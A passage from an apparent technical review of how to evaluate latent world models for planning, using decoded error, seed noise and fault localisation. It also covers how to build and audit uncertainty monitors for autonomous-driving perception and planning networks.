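### The frozen-decoder protocol

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measure the predictor's error in terms of the simulator's true state, such as positions and angles. Their protocol does with numbers what LePlanner's three rows of images do by eye:

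1. Freeze the world model and encode real images from recorded episodes.
2. Fit a decoder $D$ that predicts the true state from these latents. Cheung and He used a two-layer network with 512 hidden units.
3. Freeze the decoder.
4. On separate test episodes, encode the real next image, decode the latent and compare the result with the true next state $s_{t+1}$.
5. Give the predictor the current latent and the true action. Decode its prediction with the same decoder and compare the result with the same true state.
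6. Subtract the error in step 4 from the error in step 5.

The three errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{repr}} &= d\big(D(z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \\
E_{\text{pred}} &= d\big(D(\hat{z}_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \\
E_{\text{excess}} &= E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d$ is the squared error divided by the variance, averaged over the parts of the state. Zhang and colleagues used this ratio for their probes. The square root of $d$ gives the typical error in standard deviations. If a block's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a score of 0.01 for position corresponds to an error of about 1 cm.

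Step 5 is necessary because a probe on the encoder's output cannot reveal a bad predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in a simulation where they added noise only to the predicted transitions. The probes still recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 1, while the controller's reward fell.

The decoder must not train on predicted latents. Suppose the predictor always puts the block 1 cm too far left. A decoder fitted to its predictions could learn to shift the block 1 cm to the right, and the error would no longer appear in the score. However, the decoder stays fixed only between steps 4 and 5, and it must still be refitted if the encoder is trained further.

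If the predictor is perfect, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ equals $z_{t+1}$ and $E_{\text{excess}}$ is exactly 0, however bad the decoder is. But an excess of 0 does not prove that the predictor is perfect. For one part of the state, let $u = D(z_{t+1}) - s_{t+1}$ be the error on the real latent and $v = D(\hat{z}_{t+1}) - D(z_{t+1})$ the change that the predictor causes. Before division by the variance, the excess for one prediction is

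$$(u+v)^2 - u^2 = v^2 + 2uv.$$

If the decoder puts the block 2 cm too far right and the predictor's mistake moves it 1 cm left, the excess is $1 - 4 = -3$ cm². Such cancellations may average out over many predictions, but they add noise when $u$ is large. Reporting the average of $v^2$ as well avoids the cancellation.

#### Three tasks, three different results

Cheung and He applied the protocol to LeWorldModel on PushT, on the doorway task TwoRooms, and on OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. The excess and its share are calculated from the first two columns.

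| Task | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | $E_{\text{excess}}$ | Excess as share of $E_{\text{pred}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| TwoRooms | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

On TwoRooms, the decoder works almost perfectly on real latents, so nearly all the error comes from the predictor. On PushT, more than three quarters of the error remains even when the decoder is given real latents. Five more epochs (passes through the training data) lowered $E_{\text{pred}}$ on PushT by 39.7% and $E_{\text{excess}}$ by 61.5%. Because the excess was only 22% of the total error, its fall explains roughly a third of the improvement. The rest came from latents that were easier to decode, but a tester who looked only at $E_{\text{pred}}$ would have credited the whole improvement to the predictor.

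On OGBench-Cube, the protocol has almost no power to detect a better predictor, because even a perfect one would lower $E_{\text{pred}}$ by only 0.3%. The estimated excess is so small that it sometimes turned negative when Cheung and He resampled the data. The low excess doesn't show that the predictor is good, either, because if the decoder can't recover the cube's orientation from real latents, its output won't reveal when a prediction gets the orientation wrong.

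Large faults still show up in $E_{\text{pred}}$. When Cheung and He gave each predictor an action from a different moment, $E_{\text{pred}}$ rose 2.1-fold on OGBench-Cube (an excess of about 0.27), 29-fold on PushT and 16-fold on TwoRooms, so all three predictors use the action.

Cheung and He also conclude that the OGBench-Cube predictor is worse than assuming constant velocity, because its skill score against that baseline is −0.74. The comparison is unfair to the predictor because the baseline starts from the true state and so avoids the decoder's error. If skill is defined as usual, as 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's error to the baseline's, the baseline's error is about 0.141, and even a perfect predictor would have a skill of −0.73. A fairer baseline would extrapolate from decoded states.

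### Does the decoder work on predicted latents?

As with decoded images, the decoder may have to extrapolate when given a predicted latent, so part of $E_{\text{excess}}$ may come from the decoder.

To check this, Cheung and He measured latent drift, $\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|$, which does not involve the decoder. Across 15 versions of the PushT model, average drift correlated with average excess at 0.85, and the main results were the same when drift was the measure of error. Drift has the scale problem described above, but these versions all came from the same starting weights and their latents had comparable scales.

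For individual predictions on PushT, the correlation was only 0.01, so drift does not indicate which decoded predictions are wrong. Agreement between the averages does not rule out extrapolation, because a latent far from all real ones can raise both the drift and the decoder's error. The agreement does show that the conclusions about planning don't depend on the decoder.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Singh trained a small network to estimate from two real latents how many frames separate the moments they represent, then replaced one of the latents with a predicted one. The average error rose only from 12.5 to 12.9 frames in Singh's own model, but from 10.4 to 18.0 with the published LeWorldModel weights.

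Some of that increase could come from errors in the predictions themselves. But when Singh also included predicted latents in the fitting, the error on them was only 8.2 frames. So the predicted latents still contained much of the information, which the original network had failed to decode. A decoder that works well on one model's predictions can evidently fail on another's.

There are several ways to look for this problem:

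- Fit a linear decoder as well. Singh found that a linear readout of position held up better on the published weights.
- Decode the predicted latent into an image, encode that image and measure how far the result is from the original latent. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that this distance tracked the actual prediction error over 9,000 held-out sequences. They divide it by the latent's usual movement per step, because fast scenes otherwise score worse.
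- Measure the distance from each predicted latent to the nearest latent of a real image, and compare it with the usual distance between real latents.

Singh used a nearest-neighbour check of this kind on evaluation images from a simplified copy of TwoRooms. The copy looked almost identical to the original, but its latents were 61.0 from the nearest real latent, compared with a normal spacing of 2.4. The planning results from the copy, which covered three training runs, were therefore worthless. The position probe's $R^2$ had stayed at 0.99 throughout because Singh had scored it only on images from the original.

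### Lower error without better planning

Cheung and He then asked whether a lower decoded error leads to better planning. They trained the published PushT model for five more epochs, repeated this with three random seeds, and tested the model after each epoch. The planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal in latent space, samples new ones around them and repeats. They ran each planning test of 50 attempts with three further seeds.

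| Extra epochs | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Drift | Success, all starts | Success, starts with little training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 1.123 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 0.839 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 0.814 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 0.787 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 0.774 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 0.768 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch reduced the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by a further 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Among the 15 models from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

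A success rate of 94% leaves little room for improvement, so Cheung and He also looked at starts where the block was in a part of the workspace with little training data. The success rate there began at 80% and also stopped rising after the first epoch. Training on more data from these areas did not clearly improve planning either.

The plateau is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The first epoch lowered the error by 0.00107, and the next four together by only 0.00026. At the first epoch's rate of 4.4 points per 0.00107, those four epochs would have added about 1.1 points. The experiment can't reliably distinguish a gain of 1.1 points from one of 0.2, and a trend that small could easily produce a correlation near zero. In practice, though, the error was still no guide to which of the 15 models planned best.

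Comparing tasks gives a more striking result.

| Task, after five more epochs | Change in $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Change in success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | −93.1% | −0.7 points (−4.2 to +3.1) |
| PushT | −39.7% | +4.9 points (+1.1 to +8.9) |
| OGBench-Cube | −0.3% | +1.1 points (−4.7 to +6.7) |

The largest reduction in error, 93% in TwoRooms, brought no detectable planning gain, and the only clear gain came with a reduction less than half as large. However, the same percentage reduction can matter more in some tasks than in others. The TwoRooms predictor may already have been accurate enough for its planner, in which case better predictions could not help much.

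#### Why the two can diverge

A planner chooses between actions, so the differences between their outcomes matter more than the exact values. Suppose a block has to reach 20 cm, and two actions would actually move it to 10 cm and 12 cm. Model A predicts 13 cm and 15 cm. Its mean squared error is 9 cm², but a planner using it would correctly choose the second action. Model B predicts 11.5 cm and 10.5 cm. Its error is only 2.25 cm², but a planner using it would choose the first action, which is the wrong one.

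Min and colleagues separate these two kinds of error. Take $K$ action sequences from the same start. Let $e_j$ be the predicted final latent of sequence $j$ minus the true one, and $\bar{e}$ the average of these errors. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar{e}\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j - \bar{e}\|^2.$$

The term $\|\bar{e}\|^2$ is the error that all the sequences share, and the remaining term is the error in the differences between them. Model A has only shared error.

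Shared error was the larger part of the error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, replacing the predicted differences with the true ones improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the shared error did, even though it left more total error. Shared error can still matter, because it may move some predictions towards the goal and others past it. When Min and colleagues executed the selected actions in another experiment, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

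The distance to the goal also matters. Singh's reproduction compared three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRooms, measuring their one-step error relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

| One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

Models with lower error planned better for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best planner for distant ones. Prediction error may not be the cause, because that model also received one image at a time instead of three. Each version was also trained only once.

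*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* traces the failure on far goals to the planner's cost function, a fault that no measurement of the predictor's error would have found. Latent distance to the goal stopped rising about 80 units away and fell beyond about 120, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. A linear probe recovered position from the same latents with an $R^2$ of 0.99. When Singh made the planner compare decoded positions instead of latents, without changing the encoder or predictor, success with the most accurate model rose from 26% to 88%.

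A world model can also predict poorly and still support good control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that two other world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predicted latents soon diverged from the encoded ones. Both use a controller trained on reward, which may compensate for bad predictions.

Predictor tests are more useful for rejecting broken models than for ranking working ones. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* measured how strongly predictions respond to the action. Every model below a certain sensitivity failed at planning, but models above it had success rates ranging from 1% to 83%.

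### Seed noise and missing controls

Relying on a single planning test could have given Cheung and He a confident but false result. When they tested the same models with different planning seeds, success rates ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% on TwoRooms and from 58% to 84% on OGBench-Cube. Each of these ranges is wider than the largest effect of extra training on any task, which was 4.9 points.

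Much of this spread is ordinary sampling error. With 50 attempts and a true success rate $p$, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}},$$

which is 4.2 points for $p = 0.9$ and 6.5 points for $p = 0.7$. Using the same planning seeds for both models removes some of the noise from the comparison. Training seeds also vary, and Cheung and He warn that three of them are too few for well-calibrated intervals.

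The other mistake would have been to omit a matched control. Cheung and He had originally proposed a new training method, an auxiliary head that predicts the physical state from the encoder's latents. Five epochs with this head lowered $E_{\text{pred}}$ on TwoRooms by 91.8%, but five epochs of ordinary training lowered it by 93.1%, so the head had not caused the improvement. Planning success did not clearly differ between the two methods on any task.

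The details of the planning test can affect the result more than the model does. With the published LeWorldModel weights, Singh measured 84% success on TwoRooms for goals 25 steps away and 14% for goals 100 steps away, even though the planner had three times as many steps for the far goals. LeWorldModel's paper and its code specify different settings, and only those in the code reproduce the published result.

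### Finding the faulty module

*Mind the Gap* shows how decoded predictions can narrow down the cause of a failure. It adds a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. A high-level planner searches for "macro-actions", vectors that each summarise several ordinary actions, and a high-level predictor turns them into intermediate latents called subgoals. The original planner then tries to reach each subgoal.

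On PushT with goals 50 steps away, this succeeded in only 38.7% of attempts, compared with 52.7% without the extra level. Yet the high-level predictor's latents decoded into nearly correct images, as described earlier. The paper ran two further tests to locate the fault:

- It replaced the generated subgoals with latents of real future images. Success rose to 73.3%, so the low-level planner could often reach good subgoals.
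- It compared the predictor's errors on macro-actions from recorded data and on those chosen by the planner. For the first subgoal, the error was 0.081 on recorded macro-actions and 0.347 on chosen ones. For the second, it was 0.216 and 0.011.

The planner had found macro-actions that were predicted to end almost exactly at the goal but had a poor intermediate subgoal. The main fault was in the search, since keeping it close to macro-actions from the training data raised success to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the system also followed a fixed sequence of subgoals.

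The good image scores came from predictions for recorded macro-actions, but the subgoals the planner chose decoded into diffuse images. A tester who decodes only predictions for recorded actions can miss this kind of failure, because a planner searches for actions that score well under the predictor, including those that score well only because the prediction is wrong. The decoder was also trained partly on predicted latents, so its scores may understate the predictor's error.

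Min and colleagues test for failures of the planner's cost by running 300 action sequences from the same simulated start and ranking them by how close each really comes to the goal. They then rank the same sequences by latent distance to the goal, once with predicted final latents and once with latents of the real final images. For LeWorldModel on PushT, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.19 with predicted latents and 0.63 with real ones, so prediction lost much of the ordering. On OGBench-Cube, both correlations were near zero, so even perfect predictions would not have made latent distance a useful cost for choosing among those sequences.

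Together, these tests suggest where to look:

| Finding | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| $E_{\text{repr}}$ is high | Encoder or decoder |
| $E_{\text{repr}}$ is low and $E_{\text{excess}}$ is high | Predictor, if the decoder works on predicted latents |
| Predictions are good for recorded actions but bad for the planner's choices | Search, which exploits the predictor's mistakes |
| Latents of real outcomes rank actions badly | Planner's cost, or missing information in the latent |
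| The cost ranks actions well, but the system still fails | Search or execution |

A good ranking does not guarantee success either. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares PushT models, including two versions that had almost the same average correlation between latent and real costs (0.42 and 0.41) but success rates of 64% and 93%.

### A checklist for reporting decoded error

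1. Identify the exact weights, the latent and the decoder's design. State which episodes the decoder trained on and confirm that it never trained on predicted latents.
2. Give $E_{\text{repr}}$, $E_{\text{pred}}$ and $E_{\text{excess}}$ as absolute values, not only as percentage changes. Add the error for each quantity in its own unit, such as millimetres or degrees.
3. State the excess as a share of $E_{\text{pred}}$. If it is tiny, say that the test cannot rank predictors.
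4. Include a baseline that passes through the same decoder, such as the decoded current state, and the error after shuffling the actions.
5. Report latent drift and at least one check that the decoder works on predicted latents.
6. Measure the error over as many steps as the planner looks ahead, feeding each prediction back into the predictor. Include action sequences that the planner chose.
7. Report task success separately, with the goal distance, the step limit and the number of attempts.
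8. Use several training seeds and the same planning seeds for every model, and show how much the unchanged model's results vary.
9. Compare any new training method with an equal amount of ordinary training from the same starting weights.

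## Estimating uncertainty and predicting failures

Measuring a module's error requires true values, which a car on the road doesn't have. The car can instead compute an uncertainty signal from the latent, a number that should be high when the module's output is likely to be wrong. A monitor triggers a response, such as braking, when this number exceeds a threshold. The signal is useful only if it predicts failures better than the information the car already has, and if the next module uses it well.

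### Four ways to compute a confidence signal

#### Density

A density score measures how unusual a latent is compared with the latents from training. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, computed one as follows:

1. Standardise each number in the latent by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the result to 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which the training latents vary most.
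3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the reduced training latents. They used 32 or 64 components.
4. Score a new latent by its negative log likelihood under the mixture.

If $r$ is the reduced latent and component $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the score is

$$u(z) = -\log \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

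For a single component and one number with standard deviation 1, the score is 0.92 at the centre and 5.42 at three standard deviations from it. The method needs no examples of failure, but it treats all unusual directions alike, and PCA may discard a direction that varies little yet matters a great deal.

#### A failure probe

A failure probe learns from examples. The tester labels each training frame $F = 1$ if the module's error exceeded a threshold and $F = 0$ otherwise, then fits a small network $g$ to the frozen latents:

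$$P(F = 1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(z)}}.$$

In a variant called loss prediction, the probe estimates the size of the network's loss. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this to a planner's collision loss in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, but predicted only whether the loss was above zero. The size of that loss depends on how far two boxes overlap, not on speed, so it is a poor measure of how bad a crash would be.

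#### Disagreement between two heads

If two heads decode the same scene differently, at least one of them is wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, added a second head to networks that draw a map from camera images. The main head uses features from the last block of the image network. The auxiliary head uses the block before it and has dropout, which makes the two heads differ more. For class probabilities $c$ and $c'$ and positions $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the uncertainties are

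$$\Delta c = (c - c')^2, \qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu \log \frac{\mu}{\mu'}\right].$$

If one head gives "lane divider" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, $\Delta c$ is 0.16. The formula for $\beta$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence only if $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are probability distributions. For plain coordinates it can be negative, for example −0.09 for $\mu = 0.4$ and $\mu' = 0.5$, so the squared distance would be a better choice there.

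Sun and colleagues derive that disagreement between two heads is proportional to the standard deviation of the network's weights given the data, a common definition of model uncertainty. The derivation assumes that the two heads' weights are independent draws from one distribution. Their own heads don't satisfy this assumption, since the heads use different layers and only one has dropout. Heads trained on the same labels can also agree on the same mistake, so disagreement doesn't reveal it. The votes that Wu and colleagues collected from their decodable networks, described earlier, can miss mistakes for the same reason.

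#### The entropy of a classifier

Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, built MoNet, a network that drives a small robot car through corridors. Its planning module passes a latent "decision" $h$ to its control module. After training, they fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) that assigns this latent to one of four tasks: driving straight, turning left, turning right or avoiding a collision. The classifier computes a score $f_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$ for each task, and a sigmoid converts it to a probability:

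$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(E_k f_k + F_k)}.$$

The constants $E_k$ and $F_k$ are fitted to labelled examples. The uncertainty is the entropy of the four probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which ranges from 0 to 2 bits.

For example, let $E_k = -2$ and $F_k = 0$ for every task. In a corridor, suppose the score is 1.5 for driving straight and −1.5 for each of the other three tasks. The sigmoid gives 0.953 for driving straight and 0.047 for each of the others. These values don't add up to 1 because they come from four separate classifiers. Dividing by their sum gives 0.87 for driving straight and 0.043 for each of the others, with an entropy of 0.76 bits. Near a left turn, suppose the scores for straight and left are both 0.5 while the other two stay at −1.5. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy rises to 1.33 bits.

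The real robot's entropy also rose above 1.0 whenever it had to change its behaviour, such as near intersections and obstacles. But the robot completed all 16 of its turns and 18 of its 19 obstacle manoeuvres, so high entropy mostly came before success. High entropy shows that the robot is between two tasks. One failure in 143 attempts is too few to tell whether it also predicts errors.

### Calibration

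A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency: of all the frames with a predicted failure probability of 20%, about 20% should fail. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, measured the calibration of an object detector by sorting its detections into bins with similar confidence and similar boxes, and computing

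$$\sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{N}\, \big|\text{precision}_j - \text{confidence}_j\big|,$$

where $n_j$ of the $N$ detections fall in bin $j$. Suppose ten detections have a confidence of 0.9 and six are correct, while another ten have a confidence of 0.5 and five are correct. The calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Halving every score from a calibrated monitor makes its probabilities too low but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. A monitor that outputs 8% for every frame is perfectly calibrated if 8% of frames fail, but its AUROC is 0.5. A good ranking is enough for flagging the worst frames, but a tester needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the risk of a crash against the drawbacks of braking.

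Training choices can distort calibration. Because collisions are rare, Xiong and colleagues trained each of their probes on all the collision frames but only a quarter of the others, so the raw scores will probably overstate the risk. A sigmoid like MoNet's, fitted on separate data with the natural share of failures, can correct this without changing how the scores rank the frames. Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar correction, temperature scaling, as future work. Decoders that output text, covered in a later section, also need their calibration checked.

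### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Density scores measure how unusual an input is, while failure probes predict whether the output will be wrong. A carnival float may be new to a driving system, but the planned path can still be fine if the float is parked well away from the road. Left turns across traffic are familiar, yet planners often get them wrong. A density monitor would flag the float but miss the turn. Xiong and colleagues therefore follow an earlier survey in judging monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs rather than unusual inputs.

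How well unusual latents predict errors depends on the network. Advani and colleagues examined LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, and the planner VAD. In LaneSegNet, unusual latents were a fair sign of errors, with an AUROC of 0.729 for the bird's-eye-view grid, while a failure probe on the same grid reached 0.773. In VAD, density scores for the camera features and the grid were close to chance, at 0.500 and 0.526. A probe on VAD's planning latent scored 0.844 for the same failures, although part of that difference may come from the choice of latent rather than the method.

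### An audit of latent monitors

These results, which make failure probes look promising, are the first half of an audit that Advani and colleagues published in September 2026. In the second half, they asked whether a monitor needs the latent at all.

#### Lane maps

LaneSegNet's error is the average distance between its predicted lanes and the true ones. To compute it, Advani and colleagues kept predicted lanes that were within 25 m of the car and had a confidence of at least 0.30, and matched them one to one with true lanes. For each pair, they measured the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from points on one line to the nearest points on the other, in both directions. They counted a frame as a failure if its mean Chamfer distance over all pairs exceeded 0.5 m, and excluded frames with no matches.

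They kept all frames from the same recording together when dividing the training data. They fitted the density model on 90% of the recordings and used the other 10% to set its alarm threshold. For the probes, they split the training recordings into five groups and used each in turn to choose the settings. They used the 4,439 validation frames only for the final scores.

The competing monitor's input is 167 numbers computed only from the predicted lanes, not from the latents. They include the lanes' confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, and how often two lanes nearly coincide.

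| LaneSegNet monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Density, camera features | 0.679 |
| Density, bird's-eye-view grid | 0.729 |
| Probe, grid | 0.773 |
| Probe, camera features and grid | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes only | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes, camera features and grid | 0.811 |

The best latent monitor performed worse than the monitor without latents, and combining the two did not help. Adding the latents changed AUROC by −0.0135 (95% interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). Repeating the comparison with five training seeds gave a change of +0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273). Training the two monitors separately and combining only their final scores gave +0.0069 (−0.0021 to 0.0151). All three intervals include zero. They rule out a large gain for these probes, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 is still possible.

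#### Planned paths

For VAD, the latent was the full 512-number vector from which the planner computes its path. The competing monitor used 24 numbers: nine for the car's own state, three for the driving command and twelve for the six planned positions. The main failure was a planned path that deviated from the human driver's by more than 2 m on average. The data split again kept each scene whole.

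| Failure | Latent | State, command and path | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error above 1 m after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Crossing the road boundary where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

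None of the combined monitors improved on the one without latents by more than chance could explain.

The first four comparisons favour the competing monitor because the definition of the failure includes the planned path. The last two are fairer because whether the car comes close to a pedestrian or crosses the road boundary depends on where the pedestrian and the boundary are, which the 24 numbers don't contain. The latent still showed no advantage, although only the boundary row tests what the latent adds to the other information.

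A monitor can also score high just by distinguishing turns from straight driving. The driving command alone predicted the heading failure with an AUROC of 0.795, because headings are wrong more often in turns than on straight roads. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. Testers should therefore also compute AUROC separately for turns and straight driving.

The comparison also depends on which inputs the competing monitor receives. For path errors or collisions, the latent scored 0.844. The competing monitor scored 0.753 with the car's state and the command, 0.815 with the path and the command, and 0.900 with all three. An audit that used either of the weaker competitors would therefore have concluded that the latent was better.

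### Marginal and incremental value

A latent's marginal value is how well it predicts failure by itself. Its incremental value is how much it improves a monitor that already has the other available information. In terms of mutual information, with $F$ for failure, $Z$ for the latent and $O$ for the outputs and the car's state,

$$I(F; Z, O) = I(F; O) + I(F; Z \mid O).$$

The marginal value is $I(F; Z)$, which doesn't appear in the equation. The incremental value is the last term.

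Suppose a planner fails mostly at high speed, and its latent contains the speed. A probe on the latent predicts failures well, so the latent has high marginal value. But the speedometer also predicts them well, and the latent adds nothing to a monitor that already has the speedometer reading, so its incremental value is zero.

A latent can also improve a monitor even if it doesn't predict failures alone. Suppose a pedestrian and the planned path are each equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the plan fails if the two sides match. A latent that contains only the pedestrian's side has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does the path, but together they predict every failure. A tester should therefore add the latent to the best monitor that doesn't already use it, and not just compare two separate monitors.

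LaneSegNet computes its lanes from the latent grid, so the complete grid contains at least as much information about failure as the lanes do. The latent probe still scored lower in the audit, either because the summary of the grid lost information or because the probe failed to extract it. For the lanes, LaneSegNet's decoder has already done much of that extraction, and it had far more training than the probe.

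#### What the audit leaves open

Summarizing the grids may have discarded useful information. Advani and colleagues averaged LaneSegNet's grid over four large areas and VAD's grid over its entire surface, and an obstacle that covers a few cells almost disappears in such an average. They kept VAD's planning latent whole, but it comes late in the network, when much of the information about the scene may already be gone. They also tried 32 separate vectors for road users, but only for the distance failure, where the score was 0.697.

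The failure definitions may also exclude the cases where latents help most. The error omits any lane that LaneSegNet misses completely, and the test omits frames without any matched lanes. Predicted lanes alone give a monitor little direct evidence of a missed lane, whereas a latent might contain a weak trace of it.

They tested only two networks, with small probes. They did not test early warning, since each monitor evaluated a frame whose output was already available. A latent that revealed a problem half a second before the output did would still be useful.

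### Studies that found gains from internal features

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Their RiskMonitor uses the unpooled vectors that a frozen planner decodes into its own path and those of other road users. An attention layer compares the planner's vector with each road user's. One version uses only these vectors, while the other also receives the geometry the planner has decoded from them, mainly the gaps between the planned path and each road user's predicted path. The baseline is a hand-written rule that checks whether the decoded paths come too close.

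A frame counted as positive if the plan would bring the car within 1 m of another road user or object, which happened in 7.4% to 8.1% of frames. The table shows AUROC on scenes that were not used to train the monitors.

| Planner | Rule on decoded paths | Vectors only | Vectors and geometry | Gain from geometry (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.079 (0.036 to 0.124) |
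| VAD | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.907 | 0.057 (0.029 to 0.083) |
| GenAD | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.030 (0.011 to 0.051) |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.031 (0.012 to 0.051) |

On three of the four planners, all but UniAD, the vectors beat the rule by more than chance could explain. In average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring frames, the vectors and the rule did not clearly differ on any planner. The rule is precise when decoded paths overlap, but it gives most frames a score of zero, so it cannot rank those frames.

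Xiong and colleagues call the vectors and the decoded geometry complementary. Their table shows that the geometry adds to the vectors, but the question in the audit was whether the vectors add to the geometry. Answering that requires a trained monitor that receives only the decoded geometry, which they did not test. Some or all of the combined monitor's advantage over the rule could therefore come from training rather than the vectors.

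Collisions with objects that the planner had failed to detect are better evidence that the vectors help. They made up 10.6% to 20.7% of the positive frames. The rule can't check these objects because they are missing from the decoded output, yet the monitor that used only the vectors ranked these frames above normal driving with an AUROC of 0.818 to 0.893. The vectors may contain a trace of the object, or only signs of a risky situation, such as high speed in a narrow street. The signal was too weak for most practical alarms. With false alarms in 10% of safe frames, the monitor caught 12.5% of these cases on UniAD and 51.7% on SparseDrive.

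RiskMonitor was also tested in a driving simulator, where the car braked to a standstill once the monitor's score passed a threshold. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the rule, 26.5% with the vectors and 23.7% with vectors and geometry. When another vehicle approached head-on, the vectors alone did best, with collisions in 43.6% of runs against 81.6% for the rule. This suggests that internal features can give a timely warning, which the audit did not examine. But every situation in the simulator was dangerous, so the test did not penalize needless braking, and it did not include a car that always brakes for comparison.

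False alarms were a serious problem on ordinary recordings. At one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. Xiong and colleagues point out that their 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a realistic target, such as one false alarm per hour.

A system sometimes needs a confidence signal before it produces any output. *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents HyperDUM, a method that estimates the reliability of each sensor's features before the network combines them. HyperDUM projects the features into a much larger space and adds up the training examples from each condition, such as night or rain, to form one prototype per condition. It then measures how similar new features are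 to each prototype, separately for each feature channel and each patch of the scene. A small trained module uses these similarities to give each sensor more or less weight.

Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to about 2% over earlier uncertainty methods in object detection, and up to 1.29% over baselines in labelling the regions of an image. The gains are small, but a monitor that uses only the final output could not be used for this, because the sensor data has already been combined by then.

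### Uncertainty along a chain of modules

HyperDUM's similarities help only because a later part of the network uses them well. Deglurkar and colleagues base their whole analysis on this dependence. They treat each module as a black box, so their reasoning also applies to latents, although their own modules exchange readable outputs such as detected objects.

They start with a requirement for the whole system. If $C(u)$ is the cost of the final action $u$, the probability of a cost above $c$ must stay below $\alpha$. Let $l$ describe how well a module's uncertainty matches its error, and $z$ the type of situation. The law of total probability turns the requirement into

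$$\sum_{z}\sum_{l} P\big(C(u) > c \mid l, z\big)\, P(l \mid z)\, P(z) < \alpha.$$

The first factor depends on the later modules, and the second depends on the module under test. How good the module's uncertainty estimates need to be therefore depends on how the later modules use them.

Suppose a tracker follows objects from frame to frame using the detector's confidence. The tracker fails 5% of the time when the confidence is well calibrated and 40% of the time when it is badly calibrated. The system must fail less than 10% of the time. If $q$ is the share of badly calibrated cases, then $0.05(1-q) + 0.40q < 0.10$, so $q$ must be below about 14%. If the tracker failed only 15% of the time on badly calibrated cases, $q$ could be anything below 50%. The builder can therefore meet the requirement by improving either the detector or the tracker.

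#### A runway detector

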